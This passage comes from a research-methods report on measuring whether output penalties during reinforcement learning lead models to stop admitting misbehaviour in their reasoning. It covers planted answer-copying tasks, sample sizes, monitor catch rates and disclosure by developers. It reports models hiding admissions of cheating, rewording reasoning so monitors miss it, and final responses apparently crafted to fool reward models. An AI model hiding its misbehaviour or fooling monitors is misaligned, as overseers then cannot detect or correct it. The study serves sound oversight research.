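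Under algorithms that divide by the spread of rewards, switching the grader off removes one source of variation, which makes every other reward count for more. The developer can avoid most of this effect by instead shuffling the grader's scores among the attempts at each prompt. The spread then stays similar, but the scores no longer depend on what an output disclosed.

Every few hundred steps, the developer measures the verbalisation rate for several behaviours that the grader penalises. If spillover is large, the normally graded copy's rate should end well below the ungraded copy's, say by 15 percentage points. The copy with reward targeting then helps to show how the spillover happened. If its rate stays close to the ungraded copy's, conditioning caused most of the drop, and if its rate falls with the graded copy's, shared weights did. If spillover is small, all three copies should end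 within a few points of each other, even though the grader has clearly changed the outputs. If the outputs haven't changed either, the grader applied too little pressure for a fair test.

Results from supervised training suggest that it matters which tokens a model is trained on. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) describes 8- and 14-billion-parameter models trained on example answers in chemistry. When the examples had empty or missing reasoning, the models quickly stopped producing valid reasoning, although their chemistry scores improved. They kept reasoning when the training skipped the reasoning tokens or used only the responses. The researchers measured whether reasoning was present but not how candid it was.

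This study's main weakness is that it starts late. Earlier training, or text inherited from older models, may already have removed most admissions of cheating. If the starting checkpoint mentions only 10% of its cheats, that rate has little room to fall, so a small difference between the copies would not show that spillover is small. The developer should therefore report the starting rate and, if it is low, repeat the study from an earlier checkpoint.

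### Planting a behaviour

A developer can track spillover from start to finish by planting a behaviour. The developer adds coding tasks in which the model can read a file of answers, as in the MATS terminal task. The answers are randomly altered, so a submission that matches them must have been copied. A judge that sees only the final message penalises any mention of the copying. In a control run, the judge instead gives the same penalty for mentioning something irrelevant that comes up about as often, such as the name of a software library.

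At each checkpoint, the developer samples 1,000 attempts at new versions of the tasks and records how often the model copies, and how often it admits copying in its messages and in its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* compared these two kinds of text in finished models, and proposed that outcome-based training leads to candid reasoning and polished answers because it doesn't reward models for keeping the two consistent. Tracking both during training would test that hypothesis.

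If spillover is large, admissions in the reasoning should fall along with those in the messages. If it is small, admissions should almost disappear from the messages while the rate in the reasoning stays within a few points of the control run. Once messages no longer mention the copying, the penalty stops applying, so any later drop in the reasoning's admissions is probably drift and should also appear in the control run.

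The developer should plant two versions of the behaviour, one as simple as copying a number and one that takes several steps of written reasoning. Someone who expects spillover to be small because models need their reasoning could accept a large loss in the simple version, but must predict little or no loss in the harder one.

Both runs need the same tasks in the same order, because training data alone can change monitorability. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, a 4-billion-parameter model's monitorability score peaked at 0.54 when its training included no instruction-following tasks, and at 0.64 when 600 steps of those tasks followed 600 steps on other subjects.

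Yan and Hewitt came close to this design in October 2026, when they trained pairs of models, one with a faulty reward and one with a correct reward. Both models in a pair received identical prompts, so a monitor could not succeed just by noticing that the reasoning repeated a hint. Adding a third model, trained with the faulty reward and a penalty for messages that admit the exploit, would test for spillover in open models of up to 120 billion parameters.

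### Penalising outputs in one run and reasoning in another

Measuring the spillover ratio takes three runs: one without a penalty, one with an output penalty and one with a direct penalty from the same judge. Repeating these at three model sizes, with three random seeds each, would take 27 runs. Measuring how the ratio changes with training length would take no further runs, because the developer can calculate it at each checkpoint.

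The same rule puts different amounts of pressure on a model's reasoning and its messages. If the model admits copying in 90% of its reasoning and 30% of its messages, the judge will at first penalise the reasoning three times as often. The developer should report the number of penalties in each run. Without those counts, readers can't tell whether a low ratio means that hiding the reasoning protects it or only that the output judge had less to penalise.

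The run with direct pressure can also have little effect. Guan and colleagues penalised the reasoning of models the size of OpenAI's o4-mini for mentioning three topics, including reward hacking. Monitorability fell slightly in only one of 13 evaluations. They suspected that the topics were too rare in the training tasks. The ratio is therefore informative only if the penalised behaviour is common.

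If the large-effect view is right, the ratio should stay near 0.6, the minimum that the MATS experiments imply, as models grow. If the small-effect view is right, it should instead fall towards zero, as Korbak expected, and should not rise with longer training. A ratio that starts low but rises at every checkpoint would suggest that spillover is a problem for frontier models, which are trained the longest.

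A ratio estimated from a small sample is imprecise. In the invented example that gave a ratio of 0.2, each copy of the model had 200 known cases of cheating, so the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.11 to 0.29. With 1,000 cases per copy, it would narrow to 0.16 to 0.24, before allowing for differences between seeds.

### Comparing topics within one production run

The cheapest study uses a training run that the developer is going to do anyway. Beforehand, the developer lists pairs of similar shortcuts, such as skipping a slow test and skipping a duplicate one. A coin toss decides which shortcut in each pair the safety grader's instructions will cover. The developer then measures the verbalisation rate *V* for both at the start and end of training:

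effect = (*V* graded, end − *V* graded, start) − (*V* ungraded, end − *V* ungraded, start)

If the rate falls from 88% to 70% for graded shortcuts and from 86% to 81% for ungraded ones, the effect is −18 − (−5) = −13 percentage points. The subtraction removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general shift to shorter reasoning. A coin toss decides which shortcuts are graded because developers normally choose to grade sensitive topics, which may differ from other topics.

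If spillover is large, mentions of the graded shortcut should fall more than mentions of its counterpart in most pairs, especially where the grader often applies its penalty. If spillover is small, the differences should scatter around zero. With no effect, the graded shortcut would show the larger drop in 15 or more of 20 pairs only about 2% of the time.

This comparison can underestimate spillover. A model that learns to leave graded shortcuts out of its reasoning may also leave out ungraded ones, and the subtraction would remove that part of the effect. This is plausible because *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found that monitorability in science, code and general knowledge tended to rise and fall together. Repeating a late stage of training with the grader off would detect this broader loss.

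### What average scores miss

An average monitorability score is too coarse for these comparisons. If one of 13 evaluations falls by 0.3 and the others don't change, the average falls by only about 0.02. Longer reasoning can also hide a loss of candour. In the two frontier runs that Guan and colleagues tracked, the score largely followed the length of the reasoning, including during a considerable drop midway through GPT-5.1 Codex Max's training.

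Scores on tests that add a hint also have a built-in tolerance. Guan and colleagues describe a model that follows a hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses among four options. It picks the hinted answer 85% of the time, compared with 25% without the hint, so the measured effect is 60 percentage points. A monitor gets the maximum sensitivity score if it flags at least 60 of every 85 hinted answers, although the hint caused 80 of them. The reasoning could therefore stop mentioning the hint in a quarter of the cases where it mattered without lowering the score.

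Rare topics, like the power-seeking goals in Redwood's scenario, need a separate count. Suppose a model mentions such a goal in 0.1% of episodes and a developer wants to detect a fall to 0.05%. The standard formula for the number of episodes in each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. Setting z₁ to 1.96 gives a 5% significance level, which is the chance of reporting a difference when none exists. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives 80% power, the chance of detecting a real fall of this size. Then

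n = 7.85 × (0.000999 + 0.00049975) ÷ 0.0005² ≈ 47,000

Even with 47,000 episodes in each group, the developer would expect only about 47 mentions in one and 24 in the other. An imperfect monitor raises the number of episodes needed, while planting a behaviour greatly reduces it, because the developer can then count mentions only in known cases of that behaviour.

| Change to detect | Number needed in each group |
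|---|---|
| Mentions fall from 0.1% to 0.05% of episodes | 47,000 episodes |
| The same, with a monitor that misses 30% of mentions | 67,000 episodes |
| The same, with a monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of other episodes | 110,000 episodes |
| Verbalisation rate falls from 90% to 85% | 680 known cases |
| Verbalisation rate falls from 90% to 75% | 97 known cases |

The formula assumes independent episodes, but attempts at the same prompt tend to be similar. With 30 attempts per prompt and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the developer would need 3.9 times as many episodes, or about 180,000 in each group for the rare topic. Guan and colleagues account for this correlation in their error estimates by resampling whole problems as well as individual attempts.

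More episodes can't replace more training runs, because a large sample from two models can show that they differ but not whether the penalty or the random seed caused the difference. If the verbalisation rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a 15-point effect takes about 2 runs per condition, and detecting a 5-point effect takes about 16. The first number is optimistic, since two runs are too few to estimate the variation. A developer could therefore detect a large effect at frontier scale with a few runs, but would probably have to use smaller models to measure a small effect.

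### Three reasons for fewer flags

A monitor may flag fewer admissions because the model misbehaves less, because it stops mentioning its misbehaviour, or because it uses words that the monitor doesn't recognise:

flagged admissions = episodes × behaviour rate × verbalisation rate × monitor's catch rate

With 10,000 episodes and rates of 20%, 90% and 95%, the monitor flags 1,710 admissions. Halving any one of the three rates reduces that to 855, but only a lower verbalisation rate counts as suppression.

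Independent evidence, such as the random answers in the planted file, shows how often the behaviour occurs. Supposedly impossible coding tasks are less reliable. If a model finds an honest solution within the limit, the test wrongly counts it as cheating, so someone should check a sample of the passes. Developers can also hold the behaviour constant by giving every checkpoint the same unfinished transcript, in which an agent has just opened the answer file, and comparing what each writes next about the file.

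To estimate the monitor's catch rate, people can read a random sample of known cases without knowing which checkpoint wrote them or how the monitor labeled them. They would probably notice rewordings such as the switch from "ground truth" to "answer" in *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT*. The developer can also rewrite old admissions in the style of a later checkpoint and test whether the monitor still catches them.

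The developer should use the same version of the monitor throughout, and preferably monitors from several companies. Guan and colleagues used only OpenAI models as monitors, and acknowledged that this might have inflated the scores of other OpenAI models. The developer should also withhold the agent's final response from the monitor, because a persuasive response could change the monitor's score even if the reasoning had not changed. In a few cases from OpenAI's frontier training, text in the final response misled the monitor and seemed designed to fool a reward model.

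### Public tests and missing information

In April 2026, Guan and colleagues released the scoring code and most of the datasets for OpenAI's test suite, but left out tests that rely on private or restricted data. The example program uses mock model and monitor outputs, so other developers have to connect their own models.

OpenAI also promised to report monitorability in the system cards of future frontier reasoning models as long as monitorability remains an important part of its safety strategy. It added results to the existing cards for o3, GPT-5 Thinking, GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking. It omits results it considers too unreliable, such as those from hint tests in which fewer than 10% of problems show an effect, or from other tests with fewer than three cases of the behaviour. This avoids reporting noise, but better-behaved models will have more gaps in their results, including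 on the rare behaviours where a loss of candour is hardest to notice.

These results describe finished models or a few stages of training. Estimating spillover requires information that developers generally keep private.

| Missing information | Use in estimating spillover | What a developer could release instead |
|---|---|---|
| How much reward comes from output graders | Shows how strongly each grader can influence training | Each grader's share of the variation in reward, by type of task |
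| How long training lasts | Shows how many penalties the model received | The number of penalised attempts, to the nearest power of ten |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Allow comparisons before and after a grader enters training | Results of a reviewer's tests, run on the developer's computers |

According to Redwood Research, OpenAI's account of its grading error omitted the scale of reinforcement learning because that information is commercially sensitive. Checkpoints raise security concerns because anyone who obtained one could run the model, possibly without its later safety training. Developers may also worry that publishing a grader's instructions would help people or future models exploit it.

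Some useful figures would reveal little about scale. Redwood's reviewer suggested taking the average difference between the rewards from graders that could and couldn't see the reasoning, and dividing it by the standard deviation of the reward. For spillover, a developer could similarly divide the standard deviation of the safety grader's contribution by that of the total reward. Reporting this ratio separately for each type of task would keep a large number of mathematics problems from hiding a strong influence on safety tasks.

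Reviewers could examine checkpoints without taking them off the developer's computers. During training, the developer would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each checkpoint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A reviewer would later choose checkpoints at random, supply the prompts, and state in advance what result would count as a large effect. The developer would run the tests, and the reviewer would publish the results. The fingerprint shows only that the file hasn't changed, so the reviewer would also need the training logs to confirm that the graders worked as described.

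In response to Redwood's review, OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions, but some claims still depended on evidence that it did not share. The reviewer found OpenAI's account very reasonable for readers who assume the best about these gaps, but "absolutely not convincing" for those who suspect selective reporting. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has done a similar review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk.

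Restrictions on reviewers can also weaken the measurements. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI models to process its models' full reasoning. AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. In a study of spillover, such a rule would stop reviewers from checking the results with another company's monitor.

In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum called for standards on measuring monitorability. Inc. Russia reports that AISI told the UK prime minister, in a letter published on 30 November, that it planned to present draft voluntary standards within weeks. These would cover the monitoring of frontier models, among other subjects. OpenAI supports two California bills that would help outside reviewers, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. A useful rule would require developers to keep the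 checkpoints from just before and after each output grader enters training, along with the settings needed to resume the run. Without them, nobody can later repeat that stage with the grader switched off.
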